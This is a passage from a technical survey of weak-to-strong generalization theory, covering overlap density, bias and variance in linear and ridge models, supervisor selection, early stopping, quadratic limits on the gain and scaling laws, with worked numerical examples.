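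Neither formula includes the overlap density. The theorem describes how correct labels can spread from overlap inputs to hard ones, but it doesn't determine how many overlap inputs a student needs. The evidence on that comes from experiments.

In an artificial test, Shin and colleagues hid the hard features from the supervisor and added overlap inputs to the student's training data five at a time. The student's accuracy rose mainly on hard-only inputs, where the supervisor was no better than chance. Adding easy-only inputs did not improve the student on hard-only inputs, and adding hard-only inputs did not help because their labels were too noisy.

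### Finding overlap without correct labels

Real inputs do not come sorted into easy and hard patterns. Shin and colleagues estimate the groups in two steps, neither of which uses correct labels on the student's training data:

1. Inputs on which the supervisor has low confidence count as hard-only.
2. Among the remaining inputs, those that closely resemble some hard-only input count as overlap, and the rest count as easy-only. For neural networks, the measure of resemblance is the similarity between the network's internal representations of the two inputs.

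In both steps, a standard algorithm sets the threshold by looking for an abrupt change in the sorted scores.

The second step provably works well in a simple model where each group of inputs follows a Gaussian distribution. In this model, overlap inputs resemble hard-only inputs more closely, on average, than easy-only inputs do. The chance of wrongly ranking an easy-only input above an overlap input shrinks exponentially as the hard pattern gets stronger, but grows with the noise and the number of features.

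The first step is perfect in that model because the supervisor's confidence is exactly 50% on every hard-only input. But real supervisors can be confidently wrong. If a supervisor confidently takes sarcastic reviews literally, the procedure will not recognize those reviews as hard and may even count some as overlap. In artificial tests, mixing hard-only inputs into the overlap group was the most harmful kind of sorting error, and the student needed many more overlap inputs when it happened. Easy-only inputs in the overlap group did little damage until they made up about 30% of it.

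Shin and colleagues had a language model with half a billion parameters supervise one with eight billion on 19 real datasets, training only the student's last layer. The estimated overlap ranged from 13% of the weakly labelled examples in a paraphrase dataset to 77% in a dataset of Amazon reviews. For each dataset, they built training sets of equal size with between 0% and 100% overlap inputs. Accuracy generally rose with the share of overlap. The student approached the accuracy it would reach with correct labels on some datasets, but on others it only matched its supervisor, or did worse where there were too few overlap inputs or the sorting was too noisy. They found a similar pattern on nine datasets where the supervisor was a combination of simple rules.

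Students might improve with a larger share of overlap inputs simply because they train on cleaner labels. Raising that share also removes the inputs on which the supervisor was least confident, and their labels are probably the least accurate. The tests on artificial data rule out this explanation for that data, since easy-only inputs also have clean labels and did not help with hard inputs. The main comparison on real data does not separate the effect of overlap from that of cleaner labels, because it replaces a mixture of easy-only and hard-only inputs with overlap inputs.

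If the account is right, a developer could look for better data instead of a better training method. Shin and colleagues propose an algorithm that draws data from several sources in rounds. In each round it picks the source with the highest estimated overlap density, plus a bonus for sources it has rarely tried. They prove that the average overlap density of the collected data approaches that of the best source. With K sources and T rounds in total, the expected shortfall after t rounds is of order √(K log T/t).

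They tested this with pairs of sources, one built to contain 90% overlap inputs and the other 10%. On datasets such as Amazon reviews and questions about dialogues, the resulting students were more accurate than students trained on data drawn at random from both sources. The advantage did not appear in every case, and Shin and colleagues do not expect it where overlap is rare or hard to detect. Because they used their own detection method to build the sources, the test shows that the algorithm can find a source with high estimated overlap, but not that the estimate is correct.

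## Which supervisor errors a student removes: results for linear models

A linear model multiplies an input's features by weights and adds up the results. If the supervisor and student are both linear, theorists can calculate exactly which of the supervisor's errors the student learns. Language models are not linear, but fine-tuning resembles linear regression closely enough that the calculations may hold approximately for them too.

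### Why linear regression can stand in for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually changes each weight of a pretrained network only slightly. For small enough changes,

new output ≈ old output + the sum over all weights of (change in the weight × sensitivity of the output to that weight).

The sensitivities differ from input to input, but they depend only on the pretrained network. Fine-tuning therefore amounts to linear regression with the sensitivities as features. A network with a billion weights has a billion features, but fine-tuning seems to need only a small number of combinations of them, or *directions*. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier measurements in which this number, the *intrinsic dimension*, tended to be lower for better pretrained models.

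The linear approximation gets worse the more training changes the features. Moniri and Hassani (2025) point out in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that Burns and colleagues obtained larger gains when they updated the features as well as the last layer, so linear theory may leave out part of the effect.

Most of these theories assume that the supervisor learned from a limited number of correct labels with random noise added. Its error then splits into bias and variance, as in Xu and colleagues' theorem. For example, if the correct answer is 5 and three equally likely training sets would produce supervisors that answer 3, 4 and 5, their average answer is 4, so the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 2/3.

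The student learns from only one of these three supervisors, so it can average over inputs but not over supervisors. Averaging over inputs removes the errors due to variance if they change from input to input in a pattern that the student cannot fit with its features.

### Features that the two models do not share

Dong and colleagues give the example of recognizing a car's brand in a photograph. A supervisor might rely on body shape, which takes many features to describe, and a student on the logo, which takes few. Noise in the supervisor's training labels gives it slightly wrong weights for body shapes. The resulting mistakes are effectively random for a student that uses only logos, and they mostly cancel over many photographs. Blum and Mitchell's co-training used the same idea for web pages and the links to them.

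Suppose the supervisor uses d_w directions and learned from n labels with noise variance σ². The student uses d_s directions and receives N weak labels, and k of the directions are common to both. (Two directions at an angle count as partly shared, so k need not be a whole number.) Dong and colleagues prove that

supervisor's variance = σ²/(n − d_w − 1) × d_w,

student's variance = σ²/(n − d_w − 1) × (k + (d_s/N) × (d_w − k)).

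The student inherits all of the supervisor's variance in the shared directions. In the other directions it keeps only a fraction d_s/N, because a model that fits d_s weights to N labels also fits about that fraction of any unrelated noise.

For example, let the supervisor's variance be 0.10, spread evenly over ten directions, so that each contributes 0.01. Four of them are shared, the student has 20 directions and there are 200 weak labels. The student's variance is

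0.01 × (4 + (20/200) × 6) = 0.01 × 4.6 = 0.046.

More weak labels would reduce the student's variance only a little, since the four shared directions alone contribute 0.04. The number of shared directions matters much more. The variance would be 0.01 with none shared and 0.082 with eight, and it would remain at 0.10 if all ten were shared.

The formula is exact for Gaussian features, and similar bounds hold up to constant factors for a wider class. It gives the student's error on its training inputs, measured against the correct answers. On new inputs, the fraction would be 20/179 instead of 20/200, which raises the result to about 0.047.

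Dong and colleagues prove only that the student's bias is at most the supervisor's bias plus the smallest error that the student's own features allow. The student is therefore guaranteed to beat its supervisor only where noise causes most of the supervisor's error. In simulations with 200 supervisor directions and 100 student directions, the student beat its supervisor when the noise variance was 0.01, but could fail to when the variance was 0.0004, about as large as the errors due to the features.

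A developer with some correct labels could skip the supervisor and train the student on them directly. In the worked example, suppose the supervisor learned from 111 labels with a noise variance of 1. A student trained on the same labels would have a variance of 20/(111 − 21), or about 0.22, nearly five times that of a student trained through the supervisor. The small supervisor has few weights to fit, so it passes on less noise. But in the simulations, direct training was better when the models shared 90 directions, and with only 10 shared directions it became better once there were enough correct labels.

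Tests on photographs fit the theory. Dong and colleagues used five ResNet image networks to supervise CLIP, a larger pretrained model, in estimating people's ages from their faces. PGR tended to be higher for supervisors that shared a smaller part of their directions with the student. It also rose when the researchers added noise to the supervisor's training labels, as expected if the student mainly removes variance. They also cite experiments by Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that students gained less from supervisors that resembled them.

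### Fixed errors, and fitting them harmlessly

A supervisor with unlimited training data has no variance, but its student can still improve on it. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give an example in which all of the supervisor's error is bias. The correct label y varies around 0 with variance 1. The supervisor has no feature equal to y. Its only useful feature is √0.6·y + √0.4·z, where z is some unrelated property of the input, also with variance 1. From this mixture, the best prediction it can make is

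0.6y + 0.49z.

It understates y by 40% and adds an irrelevant term, so its error is 0.4² + 0.49² = 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40.

The student has y as a feature but not z, so the closest it can get to the supervisor's labels is 0.6y, which gives an error of 0.16. It has removed the irrelevant z term, but it still understates every answer by 40%, as the supervisor does. More weak labels would not correct this, because the student's features can reproduce the understatement exactly.

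The general theorem compares the student with its strong ceiling. Let y now be the list of correct labels for the student's n training inputs. Let P_w be the operation that extracts the part of such a list that the supervisor's main features can reproduce, and P_s the same for the student. Then, for large samples,

average squared gap between student and ceiling ≈ (1/n) × ‖P_s(y − P_w y)‖²,

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of a list's entries. The difference y − P_w y is what the supervisor cannot learn, and P_s picks out the part of it that the student's features can express. That part is the damage from weak supervision.

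Xue and colleagues divide each model's features into a main part, which behaves in a sample much as it does in the whole population, and a remainder, which must be small or resemble evenly spread noise. The theorem applies only to features that can be divided this way.

In the example, the student also has very many faint, random features. These let it fit every weak label in its training set almost exactly, including the irrelevant z. On a new input the random features contribute almost nothing, so the student's error is still 0.16. Statisticians call this *benign overfitting*. It requires the number of random features to be far larger than the square of the number of labels, and their total variance to be small compared with the number of labels.

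When overfitting is benign, the measured misfit depends on the choice of inputs. It is close to 0 on the training inputs, where the student appears to copy its supervisor perfectly, but 0.24 on fresh inputs, which equals the gain.

In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2024) studied the same effect in classification. Their supervisor cannot fit the true function, while the student's features are better aligned with it. Dong and colleagues summarize the result as a transition between students that generalize and students that do no better than random guessing. Wu and Sahai examined the number of weak labels, among other quantities.

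Xue and colleagues also use the theorem to compare supervisors without any labels. Since y is unknown, they calculate the worst case over all possible lists of labels, which depends only on the two models' features. They tested this measure with 150 small networks supervising a model of molecules, 22 text-embedding models supervising a stronger one, and 28 language models supervising Qwen-7B. In the last group they fine-tuned the whole student, which the theory does not cover. The measure correlated strongly with the student's error in all three groups, so it could help a developer shortlist supervisors. But it has settings that the theory does not determine, and it cannot show whether a student is better than its supervisor. Li and Cai proved that showing this is impossible without some knowledge of the correct labels.

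### Making up for a supervisor's weak regularization

A student can also remove variance that lies entirely within its own features if the supervisor overfitted its training labels. Moniri and Hassani study two ridge regressions on the same features, each with a penalty of λ times the sum of its squared weights.

A supervisor trained without a penalty on 500 features and 2,000 correct labels has an error of 1/3, all of it variance, when the noise variance is 1 and the squares of the true weights add up to 1. The best penalty, σ² × (number of features)/(number of labels) = 0.25, would reduce the error to 0.236.

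Now give a student unlimited weak labels from the supervisor that has no penalty. The student's own penalty λ simply divides all the supervisor's weights by 1 + λ, and its error becomes

(λ/(1 + λ))² + (1/3)/(1 + λ)².

The first term is the bias that shrinking adds, and the second is the variance that remains. With λ = 1/3 the total is 1/16 + 3/16 = 0.25, almost as low as the best ridge supervisor's. With λ = 1 the total is 1/3 again, and any larger penalty makes the student worse than its supervisor.

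If the supervisor's penalty is at or above its best value, no choice of λ gives the student a lower error. The true weights in this model follow a Gaussian distribution, so when the supervisor's penalty is exactly at its best value, ridge regression produces their mean given the supervisor's data. No other estimate from the same data has a lower expected squared error, and the student has no other data about the true weights.

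The student's gain also depends on the number of weak labels. With more weak labels than features, a student outperforms a poorly regularized supervisor under any sufficiently small penalty. With fewer, the penalty must lie between a lower and an upper limit, and for some combinations of noise and sample size no penalty works.

A student with better features can improve even on a perfectly tuned supervisor. In a second version, Moniri and Hassani assume that pretraining has given the student a direction that correlates with the true weights, and that the student's penalty is much lighter along this direction. If the correlation is perfect and weak labels are unlimited, the student's error can fall from 0.236 to 0.056 under their formula. The student can discard everything the supervisor learned along other directions, which is all noise. The remaining error comes from the supervisor's tendency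 to underestimate the true weights, which the student inherits, as in the example of Xue and colleagues.

Moniri and Hassani also study a nonlinear model on a task that combines an easy skill and a hard one. The supervisor learns only the easy skill. The student already has the hard skill from pretraining, and it learns the easy one in a single training step on the weak labels without losing the hard one. The theorem concerns which directions the student's weights represent, but does not prove that the student's error is lower. They add that too much training on weak labels could make the student forget the hard skill.

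### Too few weak labels to copy everything

In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) remove every difference between the supervisor and the student. Both models have the same p features, neither uses a penalty, and each trains until it fits its labels exactly. If several sets of weights fit the labels exactly, training selects the smallest.

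If the student has at least p weak labels, only the supervisor's own weights fit them all, so the student copies the supervisor exactly. If it has only m < p labels, it keeps the part of the supervisor's weights that lies in the m-dimensional space spanned by its training inputs and loses the rest, including both knowledge and errors. With a single weak label, for instance, the student's weights are a multiple of that input's features.

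The loss can be useful only if the inputs vary more along some directions than along others. If they vary equally along all of them, then

student's error = (m/p) × supervisor's error + (1 − m/p) × error of always answering 0.

The student then improves only on a supervisor that is worse than a constant answer of 0. (Zeinalpour and Najafi describe a gain in this case as impossible, which is true for any supervisor better than that.)

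Real data usually vary a lot along a few directions and very little along most others. The student then tends to keep more of the supervisor's weights along those few directions, which can preserve more knowledge than noise. Zeinalpour and Najafi set the variance of the inputs along the i-th direction to 1/i^α. For α between 1 and 2, they find a gain for any fixed ratio m/p below 1, provided p is very large and the supervisor's training labels contained some noise. For α between 2 and about 2.4, m/p must also exceed a certain threshold.

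In simulations with 400 features, 200 correct labels for the supervisor and a noise variance of 0.5, the student began to outperform its supervisor at about 17 weak labels for α = 1.8 and at about 38 for α = 2.2. With a noise variance of 2 and α = 2.2, the student did better than its supervisor with one or two weak labels, worse with between about 3 and 29, and better again above that. At 400 weak labels, the student's gain over its supervisor is always 0.

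These thresholds can't be applied to large language models, because nobody knows the equivalent of p for them. The warning that a student can have too many weak labels may well hold, though. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding labels from the supervisor eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

### Directions that training learns slowly

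The training process can filter errors in a similar way. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, analyse linear models that adjust their weights after every example, use each example once and halve the size of their adjustments at regular intervals. Such a model quickly learns the directions along which inputs vary widely and barely changes its weights along the narrow ones. In their error bound, a model trained on N examples learns a direction only if the inputs' variance along it is greater than

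2 × ln N × log₂ N / (γN),

where γ is the initial step size. Suppose γ is 0.1 and the variances along successive directions are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Then 10,000 examples are enough for the first 2 directions, and a million are enough for the first 13.

A student trained in this way learns what the supervisor learned along the wide directions and filters out much of the noise that the supervisor fitted along the narrow ones. Wu and colleagues call this *spectral denoising*. At best, the student recovers the model that the supervisor would have become with unlimited data, so errors that come from the supervisor's features remain. The student also misses any part of the true function that lies along narrow directions.

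The bound divides the student's error into three parts: the mismatch between the two models' features, the supervisor noise that the student reproduces, and the error from the student's own training. The student improves on the supervisor only if filtering out noise reduces the error by more than the other two sources add.

### Why the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one

A supervisor's accuracy counts all of its errors equally, including those the student will remove. Supervisors with the same error can therefore produce very different students, as in the three-input example. In another example, from Li and Cai, the supervisors' average squared error is always 5, but the student's is either 3 or 6.

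A less accurate supervisor can also produce a more accurate student. Suppose supervisor A has an error of 1, all of which the student can express, and supervisor B has an error of 10, of which the student can express only 0.1. If the student can represent the truth, its error is 1 after training on A's labels and 0.1 after training on B's.

Weighting supervisors by accuracy has the same problem. If the errors of A and B are uncorrelated, the most accurate blend of their labels gives A a weight of 10/11 and B 1/11. A student trained on this blend has an error of about 0.83. With the weights reversed, the labels are much less accurate, but the student's error is only 0.09. Li and Cai prove that the ratio between two such errors has no upper limit.

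Choosing the supervisor with the largest gain does not reliably produce the best student either. If a supervisor has a very large error that the student filters out, the gain will be very large, even if another supervisor would have produced a better student.

What matters is the error of each resulting student, so a developer should train a candidate student on each supervisor's labels and compare the students. If f₁ and f₂ are two such students and E[·] is again the average over inputs, their errors differ by

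E[f₁²] − E[f₂²] − 2·E[y(f₁ − f₂)].

The developer can measure the first two terms using only unlabelled inputs. The last term requires correct labels, but a modest random sample may be enough to estimate it. For a linear student, training on a blend of labels gives the same result as blending the students' predictions, so the developer can also find the best blend without training more students.

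The number of correct labels needed to get close to the best blend depends on the number of supervisors, not on the size of the student. With M supervisors and n correct labels, the expected excess error over the best blend is at most v²(M − 1)/n, where v² is an upper limit on the average squared label at any input. With five supervisors, 400 correct labels and v² = 1, the bound is 0.01.

In practice, a random sample of correct labels may contain no examples of a rare kind of input, in which case it can't be used to tell which student handles that kind best. The shortcut for blends is also valid only if every student trains with the same settings. If each student is tuned separately, the finished students can still be compared directly.

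Li and Cai tested their results only on artificial data. In one simulation, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors were unstructured, but only 0.34 when they were structured. They leave open how often accuracy is a poor guide to a supervisor's value in practice.

### Must the student be the more capable model?

The mechanisms differ in what they require of the student and in how they respond to more weak labels:

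| How the student improves | What it needs | Effect of more weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks the features behind the supervisor's variance | Partly different features, either fewer or more of them | Error falls to a floor set by the shared directions |
| It lacks the features behind the supervisor's bias | Features that capture the truth better | Cannot remove bias that the student can express |
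| It adds a missing penalty | A suitable penalty; the same features are enough | More penalties work |
| It has too few labels to copy everything | Nothing extra | Gain eventually disappears |
| It learns narrow directions slowly | Similar or better features | It learns more directions, and more of their noise |

The results seem to disagree about whether the student needs more capacity than the supervisor. Dong and colleagues assume that the student's features can approximate the truth more closely than the supervisor's, but the student may use fewer directions than the supervisor, and the gain is often larger when it does. In their main model, Zeinalpour and Najafi don't assume that the student has any advantage. In a second model, where each network has its own set of random features, they prove that the student must have more features than the supervisor.

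Separating bias from variance resolves much of the disagreement. An equally capable student removes errors caused by noise in the correct labels, and it can do so through a penalty or a shortage of weak labels, neither of which requires better features. The random-feature model has no label noise, so all of the supervisor's error comes from features it lacks, and the student can correct that error only if it can represent something the supervisor cannot. The results about equally capable students therefore give little reason to expect improvement when the supervisor has plenty of training data but persistent blind spots.

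The apparent conflict over weak labels has a similar explanation. More labels help the student average away errors it cannot express, but they also make the errors it can express clearer, so the student learns them.

All of these results assume that the student's training and test inputs come from the same distribution, and most concern squared error with fixed features. In all of them, the hardest error to remove is a fixed supervisor bias along a direction that varies widely in the data and that the student's features represent well. Different features, scarce labels and slow learning all leave most of this bias in place. A penalty can shrink it, but also shrinks correct knowledge along the same direction.

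## When to stop training, and how large the gain can be

In the analysis of Wu, Zhang and colleagues, a student filters out noise because it learns some directions slowly. This works only if training ends before the student has learned those directions. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) calculate how much a student can gain by stopping at the right time. They also prove a limit on the gain that applies to many other ways of training.

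### A narrow supervisor and a wide student

Their models are *random feature networks*, which have two layers. The first layer has M units. Each computes σ(u·x), where x is the input, σ is a simple fixed function and u is a set of random weights that training never changes. Training adjusts only the weights w of the second layer, which adds up the units' outputs:

f(x) = w₁σ(u₁·x) + … + w_Mσ(u_M·x).

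The supervisor has few units but trains on unlimited noise-free labels, so it learns the best function its units can form, and all of its error comes from having too few units. The student has far more units (infinitely many in most of the analysis). Its second-layer weights start at zero, and it trains on unlimited inputs labelled by the supervisor. Neither model is pretrained, so the student's only advantage is its size. Because the student can represent the supervisor's function, it becomes an exact copy of the supervisor if it trains to convergence.

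Errors here are squared errors, scaled so that always answering 0 has an error of 1.

### Why stopping early helps

Suppose σ is linear, the correct answer is the input's first coordinate x₁, with variance 1, and the input also has thousands of weak coordinates with variance 0.001. Each of the supervisor's random units mixes all the coordinates, so the supervisor cannot isolate x₁. Say its error is 0.1. For a best fit of this kind, the average squared answer and the average of (answer × correct answer) both equal 1 minus the error, or 0.9. The supervisor's answer must therefore be

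0.9x₁ + a mixture of weak coordinates with variance 0.09.

It understates x₁ by 10%, which adds 0.1² = 0.01 to its error. The other 0.09 comes from the weak coordinates, which don't affect the correct answer.

After training for a time t in very small steps, the student's coefficient along a direction with variance λ is (1 − e^(−λt)) times the supervisor's. It therefore learns x₁ about 1,000 times faster than the weak coordinates, and its error is

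(0.1 + 0.9e^(−t))² + 0.09(1 − e^(−0.001t))².

The first term falls as the student learns x₁. The second rises as it copies the supervisor's mistakes.

| Training time | Error along x₁ | Error copied from weak coordinates | Student's error | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.049 | 0.000 | 0.049 | 0.104 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.088 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.074 |
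| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.046 | 0.012 |
| No stop | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0 |

The timing doesn't have to be precise in this example because the two variances are so far apart. Any stopping time between 4 and 200 gives an error below 0.014. If the weak coordinates had a variance of 0.5, the student would learn them almost as quickly as x₁, and even the best stopping time would leave an error of 0.075.

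Medvedev and colleagues prove a general version for any supervisor that fits the truth as well as its features allow, whether or not those features are random. If the student stops at time T, then

student's error ≤ (1 − κ(1 − b²T²)) × supervisor's error + e^(−aT)/(2 − e^(−aT)).

Here a is the slowest learning speed among the directions that make up the truth, b is the fastest speed among all other directions, and κ is the share of the supervisor's error in the other directions. In the example, a = 1, b = 0.001 and κ = 0.9, so stopping at T = 10 gives a bound of 0.01003, compared with the student's actual error of 0.01002.

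The theorem assumes that the truth consists entirely of directions the student learns quickly. Early stopping discards what lies in the slow directions, whether it is a supervisor's mistake or part of the truth. It doesn't remove mistakes in the fast directions, because the student copies those early.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* reports the same pattern in a different model, with a nonlinear convolutional student and a linear supervisor. With abundant data, a student that stops early fits all the correctly labelled training points. In experiments, accuracy often fell to about the supervisor's level or lower when training continued. With limited data, early stopping was not strictly necessary.

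In the linear random feature model too, a shortage of weak labels can keep the student from copying its supervisor, even if the student trains to the end. Zeinalpour and Najafi find that if the weak labels and the student's units both outnumber the input's coordinates, the student copies its supervisor exactly. If there are fewer weak labels than units, the student improves only when the number of labels falls within a certain range. If there are fewer units than weak labels, the student needs more than a certain number of units to improve, and extra weak labels then help.

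### The proved rates

Medvedev and colleagues prove that, for linear networks, the student's error can be on the order of the square of the supervisor's error, up to logarithmic factors. In their setting, a few input coordinates have variance 1, the many others have much smaller variance, and the target function depends only on the high-variance coordinates.

Their other main result concerns ReLU networks, whose units replace negative values with 0. The inputs lie on a sphere in d dimensions, and the true function is a polynomial of degree at most k with only even powers, plus an optional linear function. If the supervisor has M units, with M at least of order d^(2k), the student's error is at most the supervisor's times a factor of order (log M)²/√M, up to another logarithmic term. As M grows, PGR approaches 1. Under the further assumption that the network's features can be treated as Gaussian,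 the student's error is at most on the order of the supervisor's error raised to the power 1.49.

Simulations gave somewhat better results. The inputs had 32 dimensions, the target function was linear, the supervisors had 16 to 256 ReLU units, and the student had 16,384. The best student error was about 1.18 × (supervisor's error)^1.85, so a supervisor error of 0.2 would give a student error of about 0.06. For linear networks, the fitted exponent was 2.03. In both cases, Medvedev and colleagues chose the stopping time that gave the lowest true error, a choice that requires correct labels.

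The constants in the theorems are much less favourable. One version for linear networks guarantees that the student's error is at most 100 times the square of the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.1, this bound is 1, which a student that always answers 0 would also meet. The theorem guarantees a gain only if the supervisor's error is below 0.01.

### Why the gain is at most roughly quadratic

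In the example, the supervisor's error was 0.1 and the best student's was about 0.01, the square of the supervisor's. The student could remove all of the error except the part caused by the supervisor's 10% understatement of x₁. The example from Xue and colleagues, with errors of 0.40 and 0.16, works the same way. Medvedev and colleagues prove that no student in a much wider class can do fundamentally better.

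Their condition is *shrinkage optimality*. A trained model has this property if multiplying all its answers by some number between 0 and 1 never makes them fit its training labels better. It holds for gradient training that starts from zero, with any fixed features and any stopping time. It also holds for training with a convex penalty that is smallest at the zero function, and for the best fit within any convex class that contains the zero function. If the supervisor is shrinkage-optimal for the correct labels and the student for the supervisor's labels, then

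student's error ≥ ¼(√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² ≥ ¾L²,

where L is the supervisor's error.

The proof is geometric. As in the misfit theorem, each function is a point and errors are squared distances. The zero function is the origin, and the truth is at distance 1 from it.

1. The supervisor must lie in the ball whose diameter runs from the origin to the truth. From any point outside this ball, a small move towards the origin would bring it closer to the truth, so it would not be shrinkage-optimal.
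2. For the same reason, the student must lie in the ball whose diameter runs from the origin to the supervisor.
3. The truth is outside this second ball, and the distance between them limits how good the student can be. With L = 0.1, the ball's centre is at best 0.570 from the truth and its radius is 0.474. The student is therefore at least 0.096 away, so its error is at least 0.0092.

Training a second student on the first, a third on the second, and so on does not remove the limit. Shrinkage optimality prevents each model from having a larger average squared answer than the one before it, so no later student can undo the original supervisor's understatement. For a chain of any length, the bound is (1 − √(1 − L))², which is at least ¼L².

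| Supervisor's error | Lowest possible student error | Lowest possible error after any chain | Highest possible PGR if the ceiling has no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The last column, which applies to a single student, shows that a PGR near 1 is possible here only if the supervisor is already good. A supervisor barely better than always predicting 0 cannot produce a student with low squared error.

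A student whose squared error is only slightly lower than its supervisor's could still be a much more accurate classifier. Suppose the correct answer is +1 or −1, and the supervisor outputs 0.1 times the correct answer plus Gaussian noise with variance 0.09. The supervisor's squared error is 0.9, and its output has the right sign 63% of the time. A student that filters out all the noise outputs 0.1 times the correct answer, so its output always has the right sign, even though its squared error is still 0.81.

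Better features don't remove the limit, even if they come from pretraining, but a different starting point does. If fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model that already gives good answers, or keeps the student close to one, the student can outperform its supervisor by any margin. Medvedev and colleagues compare such a student to a Chinese speaker who learns to pronounce Chinese colleagues' names from someone who speaks no Chinese. The limit therefore applies to a new last layer trained from zero on fixed pretrained features, but not necessarily to a language model whose fine-tuning starts from the answers it already gives.

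### Different targets need different stopping times

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies the same two-stage training and derives formulas for the student's error at every stopping time. The formulas assume that the features behave as if they were Gaussian. They closely match simulations in 8, 16 and 28 dimensions.

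On a sphere, the student's directions are *spherical harmonics*, the counterpart of sine waves on a circle. Harmonics of higher degree vary more rapidly. In d dimensions, the student needs a time of order d^(k+1), up to logarithmic factors, to learn a harmonic of degree k. The supervisor needs many more than d^k units to represent it well.

Suppose the target function is a single harmonic of degree k that ReLU units can represent, and the supervisor has d^α units, with α greater than k. The supervisor's error is then of order d^(−(α−k)), and a student that stops training at the right time has an error of order the square of that. The ReLU bound of Medvedev and colleagues shows an improvement in this setting only if α is greater than 2k, but it is proved for the actual networks and needs no Gaussian assumption.

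For example, let k be 2 and α be 5, so the supervisor's error is of order d^(−3). The right-hand column leaves out constant factors.

| Stopping time, apart from logarithms | Student's error | With d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| d² | order 1 | 1 |
| d³ | square of the supervisor's | 10^(−12) |
| d⁵ | supervisor's to the power 5/3 | 10^(−10) |
| d⁷ | order of the supervisor's | 10^(−6) |

Here, stopping too early hurts the student's performance more than training too long. The student that stops at d² has learned almost nothing, while one that trains 10,000 times longer than the best student still does far better than its supervisor.

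Choosing when to stop can be harder when the truth has several components. Oliveira and Paquette keep the supervisor with d⁵ units and add to the degree-2 harmonic a small degree-4 component, whose share of the truth is of order d^(−5). A student that stops before learning degree 4 misses this component, while one that continues learns it but also copies the supervisor's degree-4 mistakes about the main component. The best achievable error is of order d^(−5), which is larger than the square of the supervisor's error, of order d^(−6). Each component alone would allow a quadratic gain, but at a different stopping time.

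This conflict reduces the gain but does not eliminate it. Suppose the supervisor has enough units to learn every component. If training stops after the student has learned the highest degree in the truth but before it reaches the limit of the supervisor's capacity, the student's error is smaller than the supervisor's by a power of d.

The result is worse if a component is beyond the supervisor's capacity. Suppose the supervisor has d³ units, and the degree-4 component makes up a share of the true function proportional to 1/d. The supervisor learns almost nothing of this component, so its error is of order 1/d. The student has enough units to represent the component, but the weak labels contain almost no trace of it. The student's error is therefore also of order 1/d at every stopping time, and it improves on the supervisor by at most a constant factor.

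Oliveira and Paquette conclude that the gain is no longer quadratic whenever the truth has a component beyond the supervisor's capacity. But their formulas imply that the gain could still be quadratic if that component had a share of only 1/d³, because it would then be a negligible part of the supervisor's error. Whether the gain is quadratic depends on how much of the supervisor's error comes from things it cannot represent.

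### When the student's error falls faster with data

A *scaling law* describes how a model's error falls as its training data grow, often as n^(−γ), where n is the number of examples. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask when a student can have a larger exponent γ than its supervisor, with n as the number of correct labels the supervisor trained on. Both models are random feature networks with a ridge penalty, and the correct labels may contain noise.

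As in the ridge regressions of Moniri and Hassani, a student can reduce variance if its supervisor's penalty is too small. Suppose both models have very many units and the best possible exponent for the task is 2/3. Such a supervisor might have an exponent of 1/3, while its student, with a suitable penalty and enough weak labels, reaches 2/3. If the number of correct labels grows 1,000-fold, the supervisor's error falls 10-fold and the student's falls 100-fold. Without any penalty, the supervisor's error might not fall at all, but a student could still reach an exponent of 2/3.

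This doesn't violate the quadratic limit, because the limit assumes a shrinkage-optimal supervisor, and a supervisor that has fitted noise isn't shrinkage-optimal for the truth. If the correct answer is x₁ and the supervisor answers x₁ plus noise with variance 0.5, multiplying its answers by 2/3 reduces its error from 0.5 to 0.33. A student that filters out the noise has no error.

The other route is bias reduction, which applies when the supervisor has too few units and can work even if the correct labels contain no noise. For a smoother target with a best exponent of 0.8, a supervisor with n^0.3 units has an exponent of 0.6. A student with n units, n weak labels and a suitable penalty reaches 0.8. Bias reduction requires a student wider than its supervisor and a sufficiently smooth target. Wu, Chen and colleagues count every error that doesn't come from label noise as bias. This includes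 errors from the random draw of the supervisor's units, which Oliveira and Paquette count as variance. Both papers therefore describe gains for students of narrow supervisors, but under different names.

The best exponent is the same for a student and a supervisor, so no student can improve on the scaling law of a supervisor that already has enough units and the right penalty. In this model, weak supervision can make up for a badly tuned or undersized supervisor, but it cannot beat the best use of the correct labels.

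### Choosing a stopping time without correct labels

The stopping times in these theorems depend on facts about the ground truth, such as which directions make it up. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (2026), which studies a different classification problem, describes its own stopping time as an existence result rather than a ready-to-use algorithm, and says this is standard in the theory. Practical stopping rules that use only the data are best understood for least squares, where training and testing use the same loss. Their guarantees don't carry over directly to a student that is trained on weak labels but tested on different ones.

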